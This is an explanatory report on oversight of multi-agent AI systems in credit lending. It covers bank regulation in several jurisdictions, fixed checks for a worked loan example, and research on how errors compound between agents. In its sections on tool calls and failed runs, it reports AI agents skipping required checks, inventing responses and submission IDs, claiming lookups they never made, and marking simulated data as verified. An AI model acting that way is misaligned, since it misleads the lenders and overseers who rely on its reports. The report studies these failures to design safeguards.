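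The guidance describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. A supervisory agent could give these people evidence, such as a list of the files it returned and why, but an agent that only advises lacks the standing to force a change. The guidance also tells banks to assess their models together as well as individually, since several can fail at once if they share data or assumptions. In a team of agents, one outdated set of accounts could distort both the credit rating and the coverage ratio.

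The agencies promised to ask for public comment on the excluded technologies. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said a request for information would come "in the near future". It would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has published a separate request about its IT examinations, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. That request mentions agentic AI but focuses on technology risk, such as patching software and responding to cyberattacks.

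In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. By October, examiners were also asking how banks monitor and approve agents' actions and whether they can audit agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

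### What US examiners may look for in agents

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for examiners. "Super intelligence" is the term federal agencies now use for AI. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it. It covers agents that help make credit decisions and ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could cause.

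The framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026). Real-time credit decisions are in the top tier, "critical". AI-assisted underwriting is in the next, "high", and summarising documents for credit memos is "moderate" if a person must review the result. Replacing the human reviewer with a supervisory agent could therefore move a system up a tier because it makes the system more autonomous, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer.

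A bank may also write a testable statement of what each agent is allowed to do. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that this statement may separate actions an agent can take alone from those that need approval or escalation. For example, a bank might let its supervisory agent return any file for correction but require it to escalate a file in which two agents report different earnings. If the supervisory agent chose one of the figures instead, examiners could treat this as a control failure even if the loan proved sound.

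Human oversight requires more than a person's sign-off. The OCC framework, as described in National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), distinguishes a person who approves an action before it happens from one who monitors the system and can step in. Under the framework, either may need the expertise, information, time and authority to stop an action. A loan officer who approves hundreds of files a day on a supervisory agent's recommendation may have the authority to stop a loan but too little time to judge whether to do so.

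The framework lists several ways to show that controls work, including tests in which one language model judges another's output, attacks by human testers, independent challenge and audits. A supervisory agent's verdicts could therefore form part of a bank's evidence. The bank may also need an execution trace with enough detail about sources, tool calls, approvals and overrides to reconstruct an important decision.

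Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC have allowed examiners to issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding, only for an actual violation of banking or related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk. A weak supervisory agent is not enough by itself. Exceeding the legal lending limit because an affiliate was overlooked would be a violation, but if the bank exceeded only its own policy limit, examiners would have to consider whether the practice met the risk criteria.

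### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to assess the creditworthiness of natural persons or set their credit scores, unless it is used to detect fraud. Systems that assess companies are outside this category. The boundary is less clear for small businesses, because a sole trader is a natural person, and an agent that scores an owner who personally guarantees a company's loan would probably fall within the category too.

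Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A supervisory agent cannot fill this role, because the article reserves it for natural persons. It can help them by pointing out, for instance, that two agents used different accounts, but its approval may also encourage them to look less closely. The EU has postponed these duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

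Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can make such a decision if a contract with the applicant requires it, the law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Review by a supervisory agent would not count as human intervention.

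In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only an outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted that argument, the applicant would have struggled to get an explanation from anyone, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA worked out its scores.

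A lender that puts a loan officer at the end of a chain of agents may still be subject to Article 22. If the officer nearly always follows the risk checker's score, the score may be the real decision, even though the officer signs off on it. The SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, so it does not settle how the rule applies to agents within one lender. The lender would have a stronger case if its records showed that officers examine the files and sometimes depart from the agents' recommendations.

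### Runtime checks in Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with financial and technology companies on 3 July 2026. The paper proposes checking an agent's action before it happens, because agents may act too fast for a person to intervene. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that the paper is not regulatory guidance and does not indicate what the authority will require in future.

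The four steps can restrain a supervisor as well as the agents below it. Suppose a supervisory agent tries to approve the $400,000 loan, but its authority stops at $250,000:

- **Registration:** The software confirms that the supervisor is a registered agent. This can stop an unknown program from approving loans, but it does not show that the supervisor is any good at reviewing them.
- **Controls:** The software looks up the controls that apply to approving a loan, including the $250,000 limit.
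- **Handling:** It compares the proposed approval with those controls and determines what happens next. Here, the lender could have it block the approval and send the file to a credit officer.
- **Record:** It stores the outcome so that people can later review the action, establish who was accountable and correct any harm.

The Monetary Authority also proposed its own guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025, and a lender should look to their final text, rather than to SAFR, for the regulator's expectations. An industry group has since produced a toolkit with practical advice on managing AI risks, including those of agents, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). Another Singaporean agency issued a framework for agentic AI across all industries in January 2026. The framework calls for limits on agents' powers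 and for checkpoints where a person must approve an action, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026).

### The UK position

The UK has no lending law specific to AI, so existing rules apply. Its data protection law now allows fully automated decisions on wider grounds than the EU's does, but lenders must still tell applicants about such decisions and let them contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The UK still recognises a form of disparate impact. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral lending policy that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A British lender therefore needs to monitor results across groups.

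UK rules differ most from US rules on model risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their required capital. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs and, unlike SR 26-2, it does not exclude generative or agentic AI. If a covered bank's supervisory agent meets the definition, the bank should list it as a model, validate it and monitor it, as it would its probability-of-default model.

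## Which errors and inconsistent inputs can a supervisor catch with fixed checks?

Fixed checks can catch missing fields, wrong units, bad arithmetic, conflicting figures and breaches of written limits. They can't establish whether a borrower's plans are realistic, and they can reveal a missing debt only if the lender provides another source to compare against. Most of the evidence comes from financial question answering, document extraction and medicine. The closest test on real loan files, *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026), comes from Erste Bank in Austria and used a language model instead of ordinary code to apply the rules.

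### The checks in order

The order of the checks matters because each one relies on those before it. Comparing two agents' earnings figures is useless if only one is in thousands or if one belongs to another company. When a check fails, the supervisor can return the report to the agent that wrote it, recompute the figure, or escalate the file to a person.

The supervisor first checks that each report has every required field and a unit for every amount, and returns any report that doesn't. Models often fail even this check. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on turning documents such as credit agreements into structured data, and only 107 of 210 attempts produced a valid format. In those 107, 72.9% of the fields were correct, so a complete report still needs checking. Without units, an agent that copies $900,000 of debt from a table in thousands may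 report it as 900, which leaves almost all of the debt out of the exposure total.

Next, each figure needs a document, a date, a currency and a legal entity. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that answers questions about listed companies. Ordinary code accepts an answer if every source it cites exists and every number matches one the software computed. When the researchers asked about NVIDIA's revenue, the prototype gave sample figures for AMD, another chipmaker, and the answer passed because its numbers matched. Comparing the company in each source with the company in the question would have caught the mistake.

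Dates are easy to get wrong because a document may contain several. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test on documents that name a payee, amount, date and bank, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones. Company accounts also have several dates, such as the year end and the day the auditor signed. A later document may also replace an earlier one. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test file in which the third amendment to a holdings report replaces all the earlier tables. The correct value of one holding is 164,865, but a system that overlooks the amendment reads 181,170 from the original. For a borrower that has restated its accounts, code can check whether the agent used the latest version on file, and the supervisor returns the report if it did not.

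The supervisor then recomputes every ratio and total from its source. It calculates the coverage ratio from the accounts. It calculates exposure from the lender's own records of loans and ownership, because adding up the agent's list again would miss anything the agent left out. If the results differ, the supervisor uses the new figure and logs the difference.

Rajpurohit and colleagues measured how the choice of source affects the number of errors a check catches. They changed one figure in each of 60 passages from company filings and had Mistral-7B, a small language model, answer questions from the altered text. It got none right. Checking the answers against the altered passages flagged 35% of them, while checking against the originals flagged 77%. The second check missed the other 23% because it passed any answer whose number appeared anywhere in the original passage. A lender's check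 should therefore look for the figure on the exact line the agent cites. The 77% is a best case because it assumes the lender has a correct original.

When two agents use the same input, the supervisor compares their values. A tolerance such as 2% allows for rounding, but it can also hide a difference that changes the result of a policy test. With loan payments of $220,000, earnings of $272,000 and $277,000 differ by less than 2%, yet they give ratios of 1.24 and 1.26, one below and one above a policy minimum of 1.25. The supervisor should therefore run the policy test on both values and treat different results as a disagreement, even if the values are within the tolerance. If the policy specifies which source to use, the supervisor recomputes with that one. Otherwise, it escalates the case.

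The supervisor then applies the exposure limit, the minimum coverage ratio and any other policy rules. A breach goes to a person, who can refuse the loan or approve a documented exception.

Finally, the supervisor confirms that the approver, whether a person or an agent, has authority for a loan of this size and for any exception it needs. That information is in the lender's list of delegated powers and may not be in the loan file. If the approver lacks authority, the file goes to someone who has it. Singapore's SAFR paper proposes a similar lookup before an agent acts. Voboril's system left out rules on approval authority because they do not concern an application's content.

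In short form:

```
for each agent's report:
    if a required field or unit is missing          -> RETURN
    if a figure's document, date, currency or
       legal entity is missing or wrong             -> RETURN
    recalculate each ratio from the accounts cited
    if the result differs                           -> RECOMPUTE and log

group    = borrower + connected companies in the ownership record
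exposure = group's drawn loans + undrawn lines + new loan
if exposure differs from the reported total         -> RECOMPUTE and log

for each input that two agents share:
    if the values differ by more than the tolerance,
       or lead to different policy results:
        if the policy says which source counts      -> RECOMPUTE with it
        otherwise                                   -> ESCALATE

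if exposure > limit or coverage < minimum           -> ESCALATE
if the approver lacks authority for this loan       -> ESCALATE
if any check could not run                          -> ESCALATE
otherwise, pass the file to the approver
```

A supervisor needs a limit on how many times it returns a report, or an agent could send back the same faulty report indefinitely. The FinVeriQA software allows one retry and then builds a plain answer from the computed figures. A lender could instead escalate the case after the second failure. Adimulam and colleagues also propose a diagnostic agent that traces the fault to the part of the system that caused it and writes an error report, but they have not tested this design.

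### Running the checks on the $400,000 loan

Both agents' reports are complete and label their figures correctly, and both coverage ratios are right for the accounts they use.

Comparing the shared inputs exposes the conflict, because the management accounts' $310,000 is about 19% above the audited $260,000, far beyond a 2% tolerance. However, the comparison can't show which figure to use, and averaging the two would hide the breach just as averaging the ratios would.

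The lender has to settle this in its policy. It might require audited accounts if they are less than twelve months old. The supervisor would then use the audited ratio of 1.18 and escalate the file. But audited accounts are not always the cautious choice. If audited earnings were $310,000 last year and management accounts showed $260,000 now, the firm would be approved under this rule even though its earnings had fallen below the required level. Using the lower figure would avoid this, but it would also escalate more growing firms whose latest audit is out of date.

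Neither report mentions the sister company's $300,000 credit line, so comparing them would not reveal it. The supervisor has to get the list of companies in the group from the ownership record and look up each one in the loan system. Including the credit line raises the group's exposure to $1.6 million, so the file also breaches the $1.5 million limit. The person who receives the file could refuse the loan, reduce it to $300,000 or ask the sister company to give up its unused line. Either of the last two would bring the group within the limit, but the coverage ratio would still need attention.

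### Inconsistency and omission

A supervisor can see an inconsistency in the reports, such as two agents giving different earnings or a total that does not equal the sum of its parts, but an omission often leaves no sign there. Agreement between agents doesn't rule out a fault either, since two agents that both used the management accounts would report the same earnings.

Language models are also much worse at noticing omissions than errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using pairs of notes on medical consultations. The notes in each pair were identical except that one either left out a fact from the consultation or contained an added or altered one. A language model read the transcript and scored each note. Across eight designs, it scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only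 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

Rewording the question did not make detection reliable. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one worked better, but both versions of this method still missed most omissions. One flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound notes, and the other flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

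A lender can use ordinary code to find companies that are in the ownership record but missing from an exposure report. Without that record, a model asked whether anything is missing has nothing specific to check. *AbsenceBench* (Fu et al., 2025) found that models often failed to spot deleted text even with the original and edited versions side by side, although simple methods could solve the task. This suggests that code should do the comparison even when a model has the ownership record.

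The SBA's bank-activity review works similarly, since a regular payment to a lender not named in the application may reveal an undeclared loan.

A check against outside records misses anything those records omit. A company that the owner controls through a relative may not appear in the ownership record, and the lender's own system will not show debts to other lenders. A check that uses only the application is weaker. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes an insurance prototype whose strictest rules send a submission straight to a person, but those rules take facts such as a driver's violations from the submission itself, so a violation left out of the submission cannot trigger them. The paper describes a plan to connect the rules to outside records.

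### Why a language model should call the checks

A language model can explain a calculation convincingly and still get the answer wrong. Rajpurohit and colleagues gave the same financial problems to ordinary Python code and to three models. The code got all 100 right. OpenAI's GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, solved 49 of the 50 it received. Ministral 3 8B, a small model, got 72% right, and the older Mistral-7B got 29%. Ministral dropped the minus sign from some percentage changes, turning an 11.3% fall into an 11.3% rise, a mistake that would matter a great deal in a credit file. Newer models should do better, but there is little reason to accept even a 2% error rate when code takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond per calculation.

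Models are less accurate when they have to apply several rules at once. For *FinRule-Bench*, Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) planted accounting errors in real companies' financial statements and used code to determine which rules each statement broke. Four models had to reach the same conclusions without tools. They were right 55% to 74% of the time when asked about a single rule, depending on the model and the prompt. When a statement could break several rules, they identified exactly the right set of broken rules in only 15% to 34% of cases. The prompt could also affect simple checks. Accuracy on arithmetic rules was 91.6% with plain instructions and 65.7% when the prompt included worked examples. These were older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the percentages are probably out of date. But a fixed check doesn't depend on a prompt, and as *From Stochastic Answers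 to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) points out, people can inspect and correct its code.

Better arithmetic does not prevent errors in reading documents. Of 100 model errors sampled in *FinMMDocR* (2025), a test of financial reasoning, only five were arithmetic mistakes, and misreading the document was the most common cause. Zhang and colleagues found that even the best system they tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, extracted only 61 of 100 documents without an error, although it scored 93% on individual values. GPT-6 Astra managed 59 documents and scored 96% on values, but that score fell to 72% when it also had to give each value's correct location in the document. A supervisor needs those locations to trace a figure to its source. The documents were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so ordinary accounts should produce fewer errors. The researchers' company also sells one of the competing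 systems.

Code can catch some misreadings by testing whether the items in a financial statement add up to its totals. This test is less useful when a model reads the wrong column, because a whole column placed under the wrong year still adds up. In *LEDGER* (2026), a study of annual reports, the software read the numbers almost perfectly, but reviewers judged only 81.5% of the tables to be correctly aligned.

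A model can also skip a check that it is supposed to call. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a case in which Gemini 3 Flash called no tools and invented a complete response, including the ID of a nonexistent submission. It is safer for the orchestrator to run the mandatory checks in ordinary code on every file and give the results to the language model. The model can still call further checks if something looks odd.

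The results must also show clearly whether each check worked. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that failed in different ways. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the tool reported an error, no answers under the main prompt were dishonest. When the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, 45.3% were. Requiring the model to state whether the lookup had succeeded before it answered cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%.

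If the ownership database is down but returns an empty list marked "ok", the supervisor may conclude that the borrower has no sister companies. The check should therefore distinguish between finding no companies and being unable to search. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford found in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) that agents often accept faulty data at once and build an answer on it. A monitor that checked tool outputs and told the agent what to correct reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%.

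Language models are more useful for rules that exist only as prose. Voboril used Claude Opus 4.8 to extract rules from the 90 paragraphs of Erste Bank's corporate lending policy. Five runs found 34 to 36 rules each, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in every run. Experts can correct such a list before anyone uses it. The same model then applied 36 rules to 11 real loan applications and marked 11 of the 13 known policy exceptions, along with some that staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral. It missed one because it could not determine which loan some conditions in the application belonged to, when they came from a previous loan. The model also tended to raise too many warnings, but Voboril did not measure a false-alarm rate. Some of the bank's rules are simple thresholds, such as the maximum probability of default for each customer group. A lender could code these and use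 the model only for rules that require reading.

### Unusual borrowers

Critics can object that fixed rules handle unforeseen kinds of borrowers badly. A young firm may have no audited accounts, and a farm may earn most of its income in one month. A rigid system could repeatedly return such a file or block it, even though an experienced lender might consider the loan a good one.

A failed check can send the file to a person without deciding the outcome. Banks already treat some departures from policy this way. Erste Bank's policy, for example, lists 16 predefined exceptions that staff must flag and document. The insurance prototype in *Governing the Edge* separates rules that always send a case to a person from warnings that only lower the system's confidence score. A lender could likewise send every breach of the legal lending limit to a person, but only lower the confidence score for an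 unusual seasonal pattern.

This works only if exceptions are fairly rare. If half of all files go to a person, the lender saves little time and reviewers may start approving files without much thought. The log records which rule sent each file to a person. If reviewers almost always approve the files that one rule stops, either the rule is too strict or the reviewers are too lenient, and the lender can read a sample of those files to find out which.

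Escalation does not help with an unusual borrower that passes every check. For example, a firm with a coverage ratio of 1.6 may depend on a single customer that is about to go out of business. Unless the lender has a rule about reliance on one customer, no fixed check will stop the file, and the lender will have to rely on model-based review or a person who knows the business to spot the danger.

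## How do errors compound between agents, and how many does a supervisor remove?

A chain of agents usually makes more mistakes than any one agent in it, and a supervisor removes only some of them. How much a supervisor helps depends on its catch rate (the share of faulty files it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound files it flags). The relevant experiments used financial research, web browsing, programming and similar tasks, but no loan files, so their percentages may not carry over to lending.

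### Four steps, each right 95% of the time

Suppose a loan file goes through four steps. One agent extracts the figures from the documents, another rates the borrower, another adds up the exposure and another drafts the recommendation. Each is right 95% of the time. Assume that the steps are independent, so a mistake at one makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, and that any mistake spoils the file. The share of sound files is then:

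0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81.5%

The other 18.5% are faulty, almost four times the error rate of a single step.

Neither assumption is quite true. Mistakes may cluster in the same difficult files, in which case fewer files are faulty. The share of faulty files would be only 5% if all four steps always failed on the same files and 20% if no two mistakes fell in the same file, so assuming independence gives a figure near the top of the possible range. Some mistakes are also harmless. If an agent reports the firm's earnings as $261,000 instead of $260,000, the coverage ratio changes by less than 0.01 and still fails the test.

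A supervisor added at the end, with a 70% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, would flag 21.1% of all files (13.0% faulty and 8.1% sound). Of the files it passes, 7.1% would still be faulty, compared with 18.5% of files before its check. Nearly four in ten of its warnings would be false.

### One final check, or a check after each step

A lender could instead have the supervisor check each step before the next one begins. The table compares the two arrangements for 1,000 files, assuming that every check has a 10% false-alarm rate and that agents correct every error the supervisor flags.

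| Arrangement | Catch rate | Files still faulty | Times the supervisor returns work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 185 | 0 |
| One final check | 70% | 56 | 211 |
| Check after each step | 70% | 59 | 520 |
| Check after each step | 90% | 20 | 560 |

At the same catch rate, checking each step is slightly worse than checking once at the end. Some files contain two or more errors, and a supervisor checking each step has to catch every one, whereas in the calculation for the final check, any flagged file is fully corrected. Checking each step also produces more than twice as many returns, because sound work can be wrongly flagged at four checks instead of one.

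Early checks help only if errors are easier to catch at their source. In this example, the catch rate at each step has to exceed about 72% to leave fewer faulty files than a single final check, and at 90% the share of faulty files falls to 2.0%. The experiment with altered company filings described earlier gives some reason to expect a difference, since checks against the original passages caught 77% of the errors and checks against the altered ones caught 35%. At those rates, a check at each step would leave 4.5% of files faulty, compared with 12.1% for a single final check.

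The supervisor can find the missing affiliate as soon as the exposure estimator finishes, by checking the ownership record, but it can't see that the two agents used different earnings figures until both have reported. A lender may therefore want checks after each step and again at the end. A final check with a 70% catch rate would cut the 5.9% left by the step-by-step checks to 1.8%, but only if it doesn't tend to miss the same errors.

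### Errors that the supervisor adds

A false alarm costs only time if the subordinate agent looks at its work again and confirms it. It does more harm if the supervisor replaces a correct figure with a wrong one, or if the subordinate changes a correct answer because the supervisor sent it back. Let r be the share of wrongly flagged files that end up faulty for either reason. With a single final check:

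Faulty files = faulty files missed + r × sound files flagged

When each step is right 95% of the time, the share of faulty files is 5.6% + r × 8.1%, where r is the fraction of flagged sound files that the supervisor spoils. Even if it spoiled all of them, 13.7% of files would be faulty, which is still better than 18.5%.

The same supervisor can do net harm when the agents below it improve. If each step is right 99% of the time, only 3.9% of files are faulty before the review. The supervisor misses the faults in 1.2% of all files and wrongly flags another 9.6%. If r, the share of wrongly flagged files that end up with an error, exceeds about 29%, the supervisor adds more errors than it removes. A lender that upgrades its subordinate agents should therefore test the supervisor again. Letting the supervisor return or escalate a file is also safer than letting it overwrite figures on its own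 judgement.

### What happens in runs that fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent systems. They defined 14 types of failure and labelled more than 1,600 runs. Problems with verification made up 23.5% of the failures:

| Problem | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent checked a wrong result and approved it | 9.1% |
| Nobody checked the result, or the check was incomplete | 8.2% |
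| The agents stopped before finishing the task | 6.2% |

The other three-quarters had different causes, such as agents ignoring the task instructions. A better supervisor might have caught some of these too, but the labels only describe what went wrong, so they don't show how many failures a checker could have prevented. In one trial, giving the top agent the final say raised task success by 9.4%, which suggests that a supervisor's authority matters as well as its accuracy.

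*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to another set of agent runs and concluded that verification failures strongly predict whether a task fails. This link holds partly by definition, since an agent that approves a wrong answer has verified it incorrectly.

Training agents to share information better may not do much for verification. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment with small open models in which this training reduced the share of conversations with verification or termination failures from 58.8% to 53.5%.

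Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs, most of which involved answering questions using web searches or code. The first error that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. Of the original errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as an agent claiming to have looked something up when it had not.

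In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent mentioned it and carried on anyway. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A supervisor could similarly read that the earnings come from management accounts and still approve a ratio that should use audited ones.

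An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken assumption behind it. If a supervisor sends back an exposure report, the software should therefore also withdraw the old total from the shared store. Otherwise, the agent drafting the recommendation may use it again.

These findings come only from failed runs. Runs in which a supervisor caught and fixed an error might have succeeded, which would have excluded them from the sample. The study therefore cannot show what share of errors supervisors catch, or how often agents overlook contrary evidence in successful runs. A language model did the labelling, and no human checked its consistency.

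Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, but they did not rerun the tasks with a reviewer. They also recorded a second, separate fault in 34 of the 95 runs (36%), whereas only about 8% of faulty files in the four-step calculation contain more than one error. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues' runs were often longer and their tasks harder, but the higher rate is a reason to doubt that correcting one error makes a file sound.

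Faults can also arise in the software around the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter blocked the orchestrator's request, and the orchestrator crashed. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty multi-agent runs often finish without any error signal, so a lending system needs an explicit test for supervisor crashes and should escalate the file when one occurs.

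### With and without central coordination

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave six sets of tasks to single agents and to several kinds of team, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In an independent team, three agents worked separately and the software joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divided the work among three agents, cross-checked their reasoning and combined the results.

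| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35% | about 55% | 63% |
| Web browsing | 32% | about 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | about 56% | 62% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The financial test is the closest to lending. Its 50 questions cover work for an entry-level analyst, such as calculating financial metrics and analysing earnings, and each would take an expert about 15 to 30 minutes. The centralised teams did much better than single agents, but the independent teams, which had no checking, achieved about 70% of that improvement. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting several agents search different material at once. Checking may explain some of the remaining gap of eight percentage points between the two kinds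 of team, but the orchestrator also assigned the work and could direct further rounds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

The paper also reports "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These are estimates, based on the text of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent teams produce 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows why the factors can't be ratios of failure rates. If several agents each have the same chance of failing and any failure spoils the result, the team's failure rate is at most a single agent's rate multiplied by the number of agents. For three agents the limit is 3, which is below both reported factors. In the four-step example the limit is 4, and the actual ratio is 18.5%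 ÷ 5% = 3.7.

Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, independent teams 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%. The amplification factor did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for each system's other features.

Kim and colleagues found that teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made, on average, 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. The reduction reached 31.4% on the financial questions, where structured numbers made checking easier. These figures compare a whole team with a single agent, so they aren't catch rates. But if a supervisor removed only 31.4% of the faulty files in the four-step example, 12.7% of all files would still be faulty, compared with 5.6% at a 70% catch rate.

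The size of the reduction depended on the type of error:

| Error | Rate with a single agent | Rate with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 9.1% |
| Failure to use information already established | 15.8–25.2% | 8.3% |
| Accumulated numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 18.3% |
| Coordination failures | None | 1.8% |

Numerical errors fell the least, which is another reason to do calculations in ordinary code. The large improvement in using established information would not have helped with the missing affiliate, because an orchestrator can combine what its agents have found, but no agent had found the sister company's credit line.

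The quality of the subordinate agents may matter more than that of the supervisor. Kim and colleagues paired strong and weak models from the same company on the web-browsing tasks. With OpenAI models, a weak orchestrator directing strong agents succeeded on 21% of tasks, compared with 19% when the roles were reversed. The figures were 23% and 18% for Google, and 42% and 37% for Anthropic. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, but all three favor strong subordinates. A lender that can afford a strong model for only one role should at least test it on document extraction before making it the supervisor.

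### When a single agent does as well

On average across all six sets of tasks, teams did no better than single agents. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. A capable agent leaves fewer errors to correct, while coordination takes tokens that the agent could have used on the problem. A single agent took 7 turns on average and a centralised team took 28, so the team had less than a third as many successes per token.

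The 45% threshold is only a rough guide. Single agents completed 34% of the command-line tasks, yet centralised teams did worse than they did. In a later test on web browsing, central coordination raised the scores of three newer models by 3 to 14 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced those three, and if they score higher alone, a team would have less to add.

The structure of the task also matters. Teams did well on financial research because agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. They did badly at planning in Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before it. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

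In reviewing a credit file, one agent can examine the borrower's industry while another searches for connected companies. But extracting earnings, calculating the coverage ratio and comparing it with the minimum must happen in order, and splitting these steps among three agents mainly creates opportunities to lose information. A lender could reasonably use one agent, with fixed checks, for these steps and add others only for separate searches.

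The comparison does not rule out a benefit from an additional review, because Kim and colleagues held the total token budget constant, so tokens spent on coordination reduced what was left for the task. A lender may be willing to pay for extra computation on a $400,000 loan. As with *MASCA*, though, the fair comparison is a single agent given the same extra computation.

### Failures that the arithmetic leaves out

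Reid and colleagues identify six ways that agents controlled by one organisation can fail together. The examples in the last column apply them to the $400,000 loan.

| Failure type | What happens | Possible effect on the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's unreliable output spreads through the others | The recommendation repeats an exposure total that omits the affiliate |
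| Communication failure | Agents misread messages, lose information or get stuck in a loop | A summary drops the note that the $310,000 comes from management accounts |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs | Both agents misread an unusual set of accounts |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors | The risk checker sees the $310,000 and drops its own figure of $260,000 |
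| Deficient theory of mind | An agent relies on a wrong assumption about what another knows or does | Each agent leaves the search for affiliates to the other |
| Mixed motives | Agents that pursue their own goals produce a poor joint result | An agent that the lender scores on speed skips the ownership search |

The report describes these as possible failures and does not estimate how often they occur. The four-step calculation covers only the simplest form of the first failure, in which an error passes down the chain and spoils the result. It leaves out conformity bias, for example, which can remove the evidence a supervisor needs. If the risk checker adopts the other agent's earnings figure before reporting, the supervisor will see no conflict.

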